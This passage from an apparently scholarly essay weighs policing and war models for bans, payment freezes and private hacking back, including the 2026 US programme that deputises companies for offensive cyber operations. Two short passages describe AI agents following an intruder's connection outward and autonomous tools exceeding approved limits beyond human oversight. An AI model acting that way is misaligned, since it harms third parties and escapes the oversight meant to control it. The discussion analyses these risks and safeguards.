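However, the Board never heard from the account holder, which is a gap in its procedure. Meta referred the case, and banned users cannot bring such appeals themselves. The Board also held it against him that earlier penalties had not changed his behavior. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only from live broadcasting, and the Board doubted that this penalty does much to deter people who break the rules in ordinary posts. The ten penalties are therefore weaker evidence that he would not change than they might seem. The death threats still justify removing him, but perhaps not permanently.

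### Surrender and a way back

Soldiers may kill an enemy in his sleep but not after he has clearly surrendered. Knowingly killing him after he surrenders is a war crime. His captors may still hold him until the fighting ends.

A permanent ban continues however the user behaves, and in this one respect it is less forgiving than the war model. Opening a new account is usually a further violation, and some of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board had lost a second account for that reason. Meta's strikes do expire, though, and the Board favours long but temporary suspensions in some serious cases because they leave room for rehabilitation.

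Surrender works only if the other side recognises it. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands. A user might delete the post and a payee might return the money, but software won't detect either act unless its designers have programmed it to. The router case is easier because the hostile traffic stops once the family restart and update their router, and a block set to expire after an hour of normal traffic then ends automatically.

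Some criminals will pretend to reform. Soldiers sometimes fake surrender too, and the law of war forbids doing so in order to attack, partly because soldiers who fear a trick will stop taking prisoners. A spammer can easily make a false promise, so a platform need not rely on it. It can restore the account with a limit of a few posts a day and raise the limit over time. Someone who has threatened to kill a journalist should have to give much stronger evidence of reform, because she could be harmed if the promise is false.

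### Whether explanations help criminals

Banks must also explain some of their decisions. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, if possible, to give its reasons and explain how to correct factual errors. If the bank blocks a card, it must tell the customer beforehand or immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. A British bank that delays a suspicious payment under the 2024 rules must explain the delay by the end of the next business day. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes, a rare case in which the customer is compensated even if the bank decided carefully. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British providers must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime.

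Laws against money laundering override much of this. A British bank that reports a customer to the authorities commits an offence, known as tipping off, if it tells him in a way likely to prejudice an investigation. American law also forbids banks to tell customers about such reports. In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), a businessman claimed more than $300 million, arguing that the bank's unexplained delays had led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his assets. The English High Court dismissed the claim because the bank had genuinely suspected money laundering and was entitled to withhold information.

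Platforms and network defenders argue more broadly that every explanation helps attackers avoid detection. How much it helps depends on what it contains. Telling the journalist which clip broke which rule reveals nothing useful to a real propagandist, who already knows what he posted. A mule will also notice that his account is frozen, so notifying him reveals little. Secrecy matters more for measures he might not notice, such as quiet monitoring, and for the signals that led to his detection.

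Suppose a bank's software checks eight signals and catches a fraudster by one of them. A full explanation would show him which one. Without it, he can still find the signal in three tries by changing four of them, seeing whether a new account passes, and halving the remaining possibilities each time. Secrecy delays him by an afternoon if new accounts cost pennies, but it is a serious obstacle if each one needs a recruited mule with a real passport. An honest customer can't experiment like this because she has only one account.

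This favours telling people which rule they are accused of breaking and what they did to break it, while keeping the detection method secret. The Digital Services Act also excuses platforms from giving reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. That exemption makes sense for a spammer with 10,000 accounts, but a shopkeeper whom the software mistakes for a spammer also gets no reasons, because the exemption depends on the spam judgment she needs to contest.

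Partial reasons can make it hard for an innocent person to respond, even when the platform chooses sensibly what to withhold. If a bank tells a woman only that it has linked her account to fraud, she may never guess that the link is a laptop she once borrowed from her brother. She could explain it at once if the bank mentioned a shared device. Naming the type of link, without listing every signal the software uses, would usually give her enough to answer.

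Delayed notice suits cases where a warning would let the money disappear. The EU's top court took this approach in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 as part of its sanctions against al-Qaeda. In 2008, the court held that the authorities did not have to warn him, because a freeze depends on surprise, but that they should have given him reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, which they had not done. In 2013, it found that none of the allegations against him justified the restrictions. An innocent payee may lose his home in far less time than the case took, so the delay in giving notice needs a short limit, and the bank should need independent approval to extend it.

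Independent review of secret evidence can catch a bad match or a careless inference. British courts sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue on the excluded person's behalf. After seeing it, they normally need permission to discuss the case with him. Similarly, a reviewer of bank decisions could see that three strangers had paid the seller on the same morning, but could not ask him whether he had sold them refrigerators.

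## The case for a war model against organised attackers

Notice, reasons and appeals help people who are willing to come forward and respond. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' files until they pay, will not appeal if its members are in a country that refuses to extradite them. Some people conclude that defenders should treat such groups as enemies rather than suspects.

1. Some attackers belong to organised groups that attack again and again, sometimes with a state's backing.
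2. They live where the victims' police can't arrest them.
3. Together they do enormous harm.
4. Passive defence may stop an attack, but the attackers can try again at almost no cost.
5. Defenders can therefore protect people only by destroying the group's ability to attack.
6. So they may treat the group as an enemy, and strike its machines and accounts whenever they can, without waiting for the next attack or trying milder measures first.

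Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of America's National Security Agency, has argued much of this case. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) quotes him in *Ethics of Hacking Back* as saying he knew of no other crime where the risk of arrest was so low and "we simply try to build more and thicker defenses". Baker's proposal was more modest than the sixth step, since he wanted victims to help identify attackers under government oversight.

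### How far the premises hold

Some attackers are persistent and linked to states. In 2011, Georgian officials found malicious software on 300 to 400 computers in key government agencies, searching for documents that contained words such as "NATO" and "CIA". They cleaned the machines and blocked the server that was collecting the files, but the hacker came back with an email that appeared to come from the president's office. Files on his computer later suggested that the Russian government was involved. But a state's involvement makes private action more dangerous, because a company that strikes a state's agents may start a dispute between two countries.

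The second premise is true of many attackers, but police and courts can do more than arrest people. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) describes how Microsoft has used court orders since 2013 to disrupt criminal networks, including a botnet that stole more than $500 million from financial institutions. This year, Google took dozens of internet domains from IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through household connections. A court authorised those seizures, and nobody had to be in custody first. However, a court order may achieve nothing if the servers are in a country that ignores it.

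American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). But that total is spread across a great many gangs and lone fraudsters. If a gang is likely to steal $5 million next year, a defender who strikes it can count $5 million as the benefit, not $20.8 billion. The same fact sheet has better evidence of how serious some of these crimes are. One in seven young people who experienced sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) as minors reported harming themselves because of it. A gang that sextorts even a few children is a grave threat, and forceful action against it can be justified without calling it a macro-threat.

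The fourth premise, that blocking leaves attackers free to return, is true, but they often return after a strike too. In January 2021, police from several countries took control of Emotet, then one of the world's most damaging botnets. A new version was spreading by November. Ten months of relief was worth having, so the useful comparison is between the effects of a strike and the likely effects of milder measures.

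Suppose a gang would do 100 units of harm to a company's customers over a year. Blocking the gang prevents 80 of them and harms nobody else. A court-ordered seizure of the gang's servers prevents 90 but does 1 unit of harm to other businesses that use the same host. Hacking in and wiping the servers prevents 92 but does 5 units of harm to those businesses. Even if the gang's losses count for nothing, as under the war model, the hack fails Lazar's test of necessity, because it does 4 more units of harm than the seizure and prevents only 2 more. If the country where the servers are located ignores court orders, the only alternative is blocking. The hack then passes, because it prevents 12 more units of harm than blocking and does 5.

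So the argument is strongest where no court can reach the attackers' equipment. Even there, the hack was judged acceptable only because someone compared it with milder measures, and the sixth step would let defenders skip that comparison. The premises support acting before the next attack begins, but police can already do that, for instance by raiding a bomb-maker's workshop before he has built anything.

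### Active defence and hacking back

Supporters of hacking back often call it "active defence", but that term covers much more. *Active Cyber Defense*, by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and the philosopher Bradley Strawser, adapts the term from air defence. Active defence is direct action, such as shooting down a missile, to destroy, nullify or weaken a particular threat. Passive defence is everything else that limits the damage, such as camouflage or, in computing, encryption. A login page that locks an account after three wrong passwords has an active element, although it never touches the attacker's machine.

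Active defences can be classified along four dimensions. The first is whether their effects fall inside or outside the defender's network. The second is whether the owners of the affected networks cooperate. The third is the type of effect: sharing information about a threat, collecting more of it, blocking hostile activity, or pre-emption, which means neutralising the source. The fourth is the degree of automation. Hacking back affects outside networks without their owners' cooperation, and it usually collects information or neutralises a source.

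In 2011, American authorities took down Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers used to steal passwords and financial data. A court allowed a non-profit organisation to replace the criminals' control servers with its own. When an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions, the servers sent the malicious program a command to stop. The authorities didn't delete the program, partly because they feared damaging people's computers. They gave the addresses of infected machines to internet providers, which could then notify the owners.

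The Georgians went further and let the hacker infect one of their computers, where they had hidden spyware in a file labelled "Georgian-NATO Agreement". When he stole the file and opened it, the spyware used his webcam to photograph him. The table compares both operations with the router case.

| Dimension | Coreflood | Georgia | Disabling the household's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Mostly external | Mostly internal, apart from the spyware | External |
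| **Cooperation** | No consent to the stop command, but owners chose whether to remove the program | No consent | No consent |
| **Type of effect** | Sharing, collecting, blocking and pre-emption | Collecting and blocking | Pre-emption |
| **Automation** | People planned it and software sent the commands | People laid the bait and the spyware did the rest | Possibly fully automatic |

Denning and Strawser count the Georgian spyware as a counterstrike, but they don't count the Coreflood takedown as hacking back. Both operations acted on other people's computers without permission, so the narrowness of the effect matters more than the label. The Coreflood command stopped one criminal program and left everything else running. That defence doesn't apply to a service that disables the family's whole router.

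Denning and Strawser think defenders may sometimes briefly shut down an innocent person's computer, because the harm is temporary, affects only property and can be compensated. Like Himma, they make an exception when nobody can reasonably estimate the effects. They also class retaliation for a past attack as offence, which counts against the sixth step of the war argument, that strikes are allowed at any time. A strike between attacks is defensive only if it prevents a further attack, so the defender needs evidence that one is coming.

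They argue that whether defenders should automate a response depends on what could go wrong. If an attacker is about to make a power generator explode, an automatic block is better than a human decision that comes too late. But if automating a response creates too great a risk of impermissible harm, defenders must not automate it, even if the defence is useless without automation. This rule would allow software to filter traffic by itself, but not to wipe strangers' machines.

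Lin compares automatic hacking back with a booby trap, such as a shotgun rigged to fire at anyone who opens a door. The law forbids such traps partly because the visitor may be a lost child. He finds the comparison weak, since hacking back is very unlikely to kill anyone and nobody gets through a company's defences by accident. But the counterstrike may hit the machine of someone who never tried to get in. A household whose router attackers have hijacked is in much the same position as the lost child, though the likely harm is far smaller.

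### Whether a victim may strike back

Lin deliberately takes no side on whether private victims may hack back. He focuses on the case for hacking back because others have neglected it, and his discussion of four issues shows where that case is strong.

The first objection is based on the rule of law. Citizens give up the private use of force in return for the state's protection, so a company that hacks back seems to take a power that belongs to the state. Lin replies that if the state doesn't provide that protection, some of the power may return to its citizens. He mentions letters of marque as a precedent. Governments once issued these licences to let private ships attack pirates and foreign enemies on seas that were hard to police. The main European powers agreed to give up privateering in 1856. The United States never joined that agreement, and its Constitution still lets Congress issue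 such letters.

This reply is weaker than it seems. Police solve only a minority of burglaries, but a burgled family doesn't gain the right to search suspects' homes. People may stop an attack themselves when no officer is available, but that permission comes from the right of self-defence, not from the state's failure to keep its bargain with them.

Lin considers self-defence the most important argument for hacking back. Self-defence allows a householder to fight an intruder, but usually not to hunt him down after he has fled. Denning and Strawser point out that hacking back is seldom necessary for defence, because victims can normally end an attack from within their own network. It mainly helps to identify attackers so that someone can prosecute or disable them, and Denning and Strawser would leave that to governments.

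Lin doubts that this makes it vigilantism. He suggests that vigilantes are people who use more force than they need, or who act even though the courts offer a reliable remedy, which victims of foreign hackers don't have. But vigilantes have often justified themselves by saying the courts were too weak, so a definition that excuses private punishment wherever courts are failing leaves out some of the clearest examples of vigilantism.

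The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that armies counter-attack an enemy's factories and supply lines in wartime, but "in peacetime, we call it revenge". An accused person is entitled to a fair trial, and a company that knocks a suspect offline punishes him without one. This objection goes too far if it condemns a victim for stopping an attack in progress. It is much stronger against strikes between attacks, when the company has decided for itself who is guilty and has time to go to court.

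Schneier adds that the company may have identified the wrong person, because someone else may be controlling the computer that seems to be attacking. Lin replies that defenders don't always need to know who is responsible. A soldier under fire needs to know where the sniper is, not his name, and police may shoot a man who is pointing a gun at a crowd even if someone has forced him to.

How much a defender needs to know depends on what he plans to do. A defender who filters hostile traffic only needs to recognise it. One who interferes with the machine sending it also needs to know that the machine is the source and what else depends on it. One who strikes a gang between attacks has to know who its members are and which equipment is theirs. The strikes that the war argument is meant to justify therefore require the most knowledge. Lin notes that quick attributions are usually uncertain and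 reliable ones take time, but a defender acting between attacks at least has time to investigate.

The last issue is escalation, because a foreign government might mistake a company's counterstrike for a military attack and respond. Lin answers that states had exchanged cyberattacks for over two decades without going to war. He compares these attacks to a "mere frontier incident", the International Court of Justice's term, in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, for a clash too minor to count as an armed attack. He also thinks blaming a victim for an attacker's reprisals is like blaming someone for fighting back against a mugger.

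That may excuse the victim from blame, but the reprisals can still hurt other people, and a defender has to take foreseeable harm to them into account. Raghavan and colleagues report that when the FBI and its partners disrupted the hacking group Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China bombarded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised that they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not count on attackers backing off in the same way. The law firm Steptoe, in *Private Sector Hackers*, warns that poorly controlled operations against foreign criminals could lead hostile states that work with those criminals to escalate their attacks.

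The political theorist James Pattison compares cybersecurity firms with private military companies in *From Defence to Offence* (2020). He defends what he calls a moderately restrictive approach, in which firms may provide defensive services but not offensive ones. American law sets a broadly similar limit at the edge of a company's own network. For example, a company is allowed to hide a digital tripwire in a file to record who opens it. If the tripwire keeps reporting after a thief copies the file to his own computer, the company may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

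A limit based on location will sometimes forbid a harmless counterstrike. But engineers can build this limit into software, which they can't easily do with a rule about defensive intentions. Raghavan and colleagues describe an AI agent that scans a company's network for weaknesses and finds a server that an intruder has taken over. If the agent follows the intruder's connection outwards, it may attack a third party's machine. Engineers can prevent this by letting the agent act only on addresses the company controls.

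### The American programme

American policy has moved towards offence this year. On 6 March, the Trump administration published a national cyber strategy. Its first pillar is "Shape Adversary Behavior", according to *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026). In the strategy, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. Schneier read this as a call for hacking back, although the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

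On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum that does provide for such operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme in which vetted American companies carry out two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups under federal direction.

- **Cyber surveillance operations** involve secretly entering computer systems without the owner's permission to collect information, including information for later attacks.
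- **Cyber effects operations** manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems, networks or data, and can extend to physical infrastructure that computers control.

A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve "Critical Outcomes", meaning operations likely to cause death or serious injury or to count as a use of force under international law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, by the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026), notes that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone more senior may approve them. Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments, which can demand a bond of at least $1 million. The government reassesses each company at least once a year.

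A company must stop and report if it finds that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits. The memorandum's three examples are hitting an American, a computer in the United States, or a system that an American controls. The published text has no explicit rule for foreign bystanders, such as a clinic in Lagos that rents space on the same server as a gang. The operating procedures or a classified annex may protect the clinic, and the directors must have the Justice Department check operations that raise questions of international law. The company that hosts such a server may not learn of an operation until something breaks, according to the law firm Cooley in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*.

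The memorandum also presumes that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* observes that the definition can therefore include criminal groups with state support. The law of war protects a person whose status is in doubt, but under the memorandum a group whose ties to a state are in doubt remains a possible target. Mistakes about such groups are the most likely to cause an international dispute.

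The only sentence on automation requires the National Coordination Center, which runs the programme, to use it to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate". This might only mean software that sorts proposals, since the directors still have to review each one. But one approved operation could involve thousands of machines, and a company might use AI agents to carry it out. *License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that autonomous tools will outpace human oversight and warns that they could exceed their approved limits. An agent that did so would be acting outside government supervision, as Cooper and Chertoff point out, and its company could lose the legal protection that supervision provides. Written approval is therefore an effective safeguard only if it limits which systems the agents may access and what they may do there.

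The procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing to fill the leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. The directors must produce their first status report by early February 2027.

Opinions of the programme vary widely. Tom Uren (2026) supports the idea in his newsletter *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) argues that private hack-backs are unacceptable and that other countries shouldn't allow them. In *Going on the offensive*, written for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, Bogaciov (2026) accepts that governments must protect national security but fears that treating offence as normal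 will fuel escalation and weaken trust.

*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that news coverage quickly adopted the term "cyber privateers". The comparison is loose, because a privateer usually chose which enemy ships to chase and kept a share of what he captured, while these companies need approval for each operation. But they do propose the operations, and they may sign commercial agreements with private businesses that supply information about threats. A company could therefore profit from a steady supply of targets, much as a privateer did.

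### Which model the programme follows

The memorandum's stated purpose is to fight crime, but several features of the programme resemble war.

| Feature | Closest model |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department and Homeland Security approve and supervise each operation | Policing |
| The legal basis is an exemption for law enforcement | Policing |
| A group's criminal activity makes it a target, whether or not it is attacking at the time | War |
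| Companies may destroy systems without warning, and no arrest or trial need follow | War |
| The published text has no requirement to try milder measures first | War |
| The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure | Stricter than either |

Without the exemption, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would forbid these operations. The Act does not apply to lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement or intelligence agencies. No court has decided whether this covers a private company working for such an agency. Cooper and Chertoff think the programme is closer to defence contracting than to earlier proposals to let victims hack back on their own, and they seem right. The programme answers much of the rule-of-law objection, because the state decides, but it does less for the people whose systems a company enters.

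The legal philosopher David Luban objected to this kind of mixture in *The War on Terrorism and the End of Human Rights* (2002). He argued that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government combined the war model and the law enforcement model to keep the powers of each. An army may hold prisoners of war without trial but can't punish them just for fighting, while a court can punish a suspect only after the state proves his guilt. The government treated suspected terrorists as enemies when it wanted to kill or detain them and as criminals when they claimed the rights of soldiers, so they got neither a trial nor prisoner-of-war status.

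Luban argues that each model's powers come with limits that help to justify them. A bank could use both models' powers without those limits, though with far less at stake. Suppose it freezes the payee's account without notice because of his place in a network, as an army might strike a member of an enemy force. It then lists him as a fraudster in a database that other banks consult, which works like a conviction. He has had no hearing, and there is no end of hostilities at which his name would be cleared.

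A reductive individualist could reply that the two packages have no special status. If the same moral tests apply everywhere, a mixture is acceptable whenever each act in it passes them. That seems correct, and a mixture could even combine the stricter limits of both models, as the American ban on approving lethal operations partly does. Luban's objection is still a good warning against choosing each rule to suit the enforcer. An enforcer who takes a power from the war model should be able to say which limit comes with it. A programme that targets groups as an army does should therefore also give foreign civilians the protection that an army owes them.

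The companies' own staff face legal risks too. A soldier who destroys a lawful target in an international war commits no crime under the enemy's law, but this immunity doesn't cover a contractor who wipes a server in another country in peacetime. Cooley points out that an American government contract offers no protection from prosecution or lawsuits under the other country's hacking laws.

### A war without an end

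Wars normally end in surrender, a treaty or a ceasefire, and when they do, the wider permission to kill ends too. People may accept harsh measures in wartime partly because they expect ordinary rules to return. A war on fraud has no such end, because no leader can surrender on behalf of all fraudsters, and new fraudsters will appear as long as people have money to steal. Luban similarly argued that rights suspended until terrorism is defeated may never come back. American forces were still relying on Congress's 2001 authorisation of force two decades later.

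Defenders of the war model can answer that the enemy is one particular gang, not fraud in general. This answer works well when a campaign has a recognisable end. For example, an operator might block a whole range of addresses during a flood of traffic and lift the block when the flood stops. The answer works less well against gangs that dissolve and return under new names, because officials can then argue that their permission to act against the old gang covers the new one.

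The people who fight such a war may also have reasons to keep it going. Lin asks whether a firm that sells counter-attacks has a conflict of interest, since solving the client's problem would end the contract. A platform's security team may also be reluctant to give up emergency powers, because its managers are more likely to notice one successful attack than many needless suspensions.

Permission to act against a named group could expire after 90 days unless officials who wanted to extend it produced new evidence that the group was still attacking. The August memorandum requires yearly checks on the companies that take part, but its published text doesn't require a comparable check on whether a group should remain a target.

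## Whether companies can police at all, and the other models on offer

Under the American programme, officials must approve each operation before a company acts, but companies suspend accounts and freeze payments without any official's approval. Legal scholar Kate Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* quotes a 2012 book that described Facebook's policy staff as "lawmakers, judge, jury, and police all at the same time". Police officers have only the last of those jobs, since legislatures make the laws they enforce and courts decide whether suspects broke them. Companies mostly enforce their own terms, so it is doubtful that a model built for public officials can apply to them at all.

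### The objection from authority

In 2022 PayPal published a policy that would have fined users $2,500 for spreading misinformation. The company claimed "sole discretion" to decide what counted (Chiao and Harel, *Content Moderation Online*, 2023). It withdrew the policy after a backlash and called it a mistake. Even if PayPal had kept the policy and added every safeguard that police must observe, including a warning, reasons, a proportionate fine and an independent appeal, users could still have asked what gave a payments company the right to fine anyone for an opinion.

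*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the same point about platforms that imitate courts. Good procedure may justify how they moderate, but it can't justify giving them so much power over public debate. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds that a platform's users have only a contract, without the membership or representation that citizens have.

Seth Lazar, who also wrote about necessity in self-defence, has developed this objection most fully. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) calls all the social relations that run through software such as social media, online marketplaces and chatbots "the Algorithmic City". He thinks whoever runs this software governs other people, because they set, apply and enforce the rules for how those people deal with one another. Such power has to pass three tests.

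1. **What it is for.** The aims must be good enough to justify the power.
2. **How it works.** Those who govern must publish their rules, apply them consistently and answer for mistakes. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy.
3. **Who holds it.** They must have a right to govern, which Lazar thinks can come only from the people they govern, through democratic procedures. He calls this authority.

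Good results aren't enough on this view, because users remain at risk if a platform's owner always decides well but could decide badly tomorrow. The owner also decides for everyone what counts as deciding well, so users are not the owner's equals and have no share in making the rules. A grave emergency might excuse such power, but Lazar thinks emergencies should be rare. He finds the Oversight Board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but concludes that it "lacks authority to govern" because Facebook set it up by its own decision.

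Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them meet the second and third tests. A company therefore owes explanations to the public as well as to the person it acts against. A bank that explains every freeze to the customer but publishes nothing about its error rates still owes the public an explanation.

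Companies usually reply that users agreed to the terms. Lazar gives three answers in *Lecture II* (2024). First, a user who leaves a large platform loses her audience without changing anything. Second, platforms also harm people who never joined. Third, separate individual choices can't replace a community's decision about rules that everyone has to live with. The companies' reply fails most clearly in the router case, since the family never agreed to any terms with the service that wants to disable their router.

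The objection is weaker in some fields than in others. A bank that blocks fraud enforces a legislature's ban on theft, although the bank's software decides whom to suspect. The Integrity Institute's *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* counts both fraud prevention and content moderation as part of online governance, and Lazar's tests seem to apply to both. They hardly apply to a service that filters hostile traffic at its own network, because Lazar accepts that the "how" and "who" questions have trivial answers when someone acts within a domain that is properly theirs. The service exercises power over the household only when it acts on their router.

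Lazar would have democratic governments set the aims of moderation and leave daily decisions to independent bodies, which could be public ones like the BBC or private companies with better incentives. He doesn't want governments to take over moderation themselves, because he regards states as the biggest threat to free communication and most platforms have users in many countries. Until this arrangement exists, he thinks a company can have temporary authority because it is competent and nobody else can do the job, as long as it works towards proper regulation. A platform that lobbies against all regulation therefore weakens its claim to govern.

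### Why weak authority calls for tighter limits

Most of the rules for police protect the people police act against, so the reasons for them still apply when a company does the enforcing. A payee needs his rent money just as much whether a bank or a court froze it. Public authority mainly gives police extra permissions, which a company without that authority doesn't have.

English law puts more of the risk of a mistaken arrest on a private person than on a constable. A constable who reasonably suspects someone of a past offence may arrest them, even if no offence took place. A private person who makes an arrest on the same suspicion acts unlawfully unless someone did commit the offence.

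Lazar's theory helps to explain why. People who authorise their rulers accept some of the risk of honest mistakes, and those rulers can also appeal to the community's interest in responsible government. A company without authorisation can't give an innocent customer either justification, so it should need better evidence than an official would before doing the same harm, or be readier to compensate people for its mistakes.

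In one respect, though, Lazar gives platforms more freedom than states. A platform that removes a post only declines to help the speaker reach an audience, while a state that punishes speech takes away the speaker's liberty or property. People have a weaker claim to be helped than to be left alone, so a platform may have house rules that no state could impose on its citizens. Lazar still thinks that someone who has built an audience in good faith has a real interest in keeping it, so platforms shouldn't suspend accounts lightly.

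A bank can't use this argument, because the money in the payee's account already belongs to him and freezing it takes something away from him. A platform can use it to defend a strict rule, such as a ban on nudity, but not to defend careless enforcement of that rule. Private companies may make some rules that states may not, but they have less right than states do to hurt people while enforcing them.

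### The alternatives side by side

Several writers have proposed models that depend less on the comparison with police. The table shows what each model would require. Some of these writers don't discuss necessity, proportionality and liability by name, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Model | Necessity | Proportionality | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence of others** | Use the mildest step that protects the victim | Weigh the protection against the harm to the user and the cost to the company and the public | Usually falls on the user who poses the threat |
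| **Administration** | Choose the least harmful workable design | Compare total harms and how they fall on different groups | Says little about individual users |
| **Prevention or punishment** | Prevent what later action could not put right | Weigh mistaken blocks against missed violations | Punishment requires guilt, but prevention does not |
| **Public health** | Use the least restrictive step that stops the spread | Weigh the burden on the owner against the harm of further infection | Not required |
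| **Force short of war** | Try milder means where they could work | Keep force limited and unlikely to escalate | Falls on those responsible for the threat |

### Defence of others

The philosopher Jeffrey Howard (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Social Media* that a platform that learns of a post inciting violence is in the same position as a passer-by who sees a bully attacking a child. The passer-by should stop the bully if she can do so without serious sacrifice, and she needs no public office to do it. The platform removes the post to protect the people in danger, not to punish the author, and any deterrent effect is a side benefit.

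This duty is limited. Someone who comes across a drowning child must help, but needn't hire a team of lifeguards. On its own, the duty would require platforms to remove dangerous posts that somebody reports, but not to search for them.

Howard bases the duty to search on complicity. A company can be complicit in a wrong if it provides the space where people will foreseeably commit it and takes no reasonable steps to prevent it. His example is a parking garage whose owner refuses to install proper lighting. The owner doesn't have to guarantee that nobody is ever robbed there, since that would mean closing the garage and depriving the public of a useful service. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub isn't complicit if the passenger unexpectedly kills someone there. Platforms can foresee incitement, so they have to look for it. They have an even stronger duty not to recommend it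 to more people, which Howard compares to selling a terrorist a bigger weapon.

Some posts do harm only in large numbers, such as thousands of critical messages to the same person. Lazar imagines 1,000 people who each press a button that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning a trapped man. The man has about a 63% chance of drowning, but each person adds very little to that risk. Lazar thinks banning people for such posts would be out of proportion to what any one of them did. He thinks the platform should instead make the posts harder to find, because it is responsible for combining them. Howard likewise thinks reducing the posts' visibility is probably enough.

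The argument from complicity also applies to banks. A bank carries the thief's transfer, so it is more like the garage owner than the passer-by, and it has a strong duty to look for money mules. But a duty to install lights doesn't entitle the garage owner to lock up drivers who look suspicious. Similarly, complicity gives the bank a reason to check payments, but it doesn't settle how much the bank may do to a payee who might be honest.

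The same gap appears in the case of the journalist's post. Her commentary endangers nobody, so Howard's argument gives the platform no reason to remove it. But a duty to search millions of posts makes it more likely that posts like hers will be mistaken for dangerous ones. Howard acknowledges that a complete theory would have to address bias in automated moderation. His account explains why a private company may act at all, which the policing model explains poorly, but it still needs police-style limits for cases where the company may have the wrong person.

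### Whether removal is private censorship

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that large platforms have become public forums. In his view, a company that controls a public forum must respect freedom of expression as a state must, so it may not ban hateful or dangerous views that a state would have to permit.

Howard has three replies. Platforms already ban spam and pornography, which a liberal state couldn't simply punish, and few people think this violates anyone's free speech. Newspapers and television also matter to public debate, yet they choose which views to carry. And many people oppose state bans on hate speech mainly because they fear the state's power to imprison its critics, a power platforms don't have.

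The third reply is the strongest, at least for the removal of a single post. It is weaker when a ban makes someone lose her business or when all the main platforms ban her at once. The comparison with newspapers is less convincing because a newspaper never promised most people a column, whereas a platform invites everyone to join and later bans some of them. Howard partly allows for this, since he thinks a platform's public commitments can oblige it not to discriminate against some views or groups without justification.

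These replies leave open who should decide which speech is wrongful. Almost everyone agrees that a death threat is, and a platform needs no more authority to remove one than a passer-by needs to stop a bully. But with disputed claims about an election or a new vaccine, the platform has to take sides for millions of people. Lazar's demand for democratic authority is strongest in those cases.

### Administration

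Douek wants regulators to focus on design decisions, and she criticises the offer of ever more individual appeals as "accountability theater". Her view is attractive because many mistakes have a common cause. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists several such mistakes. One platform enforced a ban on mask advertisements against volunteers who were making masks, and another removed history videos while trying to remove Holocaust denial.

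Douek's proposed remedies resemble those for a government agency. According to a review in Jotwell, companies would employ officers whose whole job is to argue for fair moderation, and would protect them from departments with other motives, such as a sales team that wants to overrule them to please an advertiser. Companies would also publish data and undergo audits. She distrusts company-run tribunals because, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2022) reports, those companies profit from the speech they judge.

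Such an audit could test whether companies meet a standard proposed by the digital rights group EFF. Under that standard, companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they are confident enough in the tool's accuracy, even if people also review the results.

Klonick thinks Douek presents a false choice. She argues that other scholars had already described moderation as a system, and that individual decisions are part of any system. She fears that dismissing appeals would undo protections that campaigners struggled to win. She also objects that Douek would give a new government agency power over the least visible parts of moderation, which is a serious worry for anyone who shares Lazar's distrust of states.

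Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts a month, and 500 of them belong to reporters who quoted propaganda. A successful appeal restores one reporter's account. An audit might find the pattern, and making the software check the accompanying text could spare most of the next 500. But the audit wouldn't restore the accounts already suspended. Lazar similarly would use audits for minor decisions and for comparing how a platform treats different groups, but would keep individual rights of appeal for suspensions and bans.

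Administration therefore can't replace the policing model, and good policing already includes much of that administrative work. Inspectors investigate particular shootings and also check how a police force trains its officers and whom those officers stop. Douek's proposal would apply the same kind of check to a bank's thresholds, but an honest seller would still need somebody to look at his invoice.

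### Prevention beforehand or punishment afterwards

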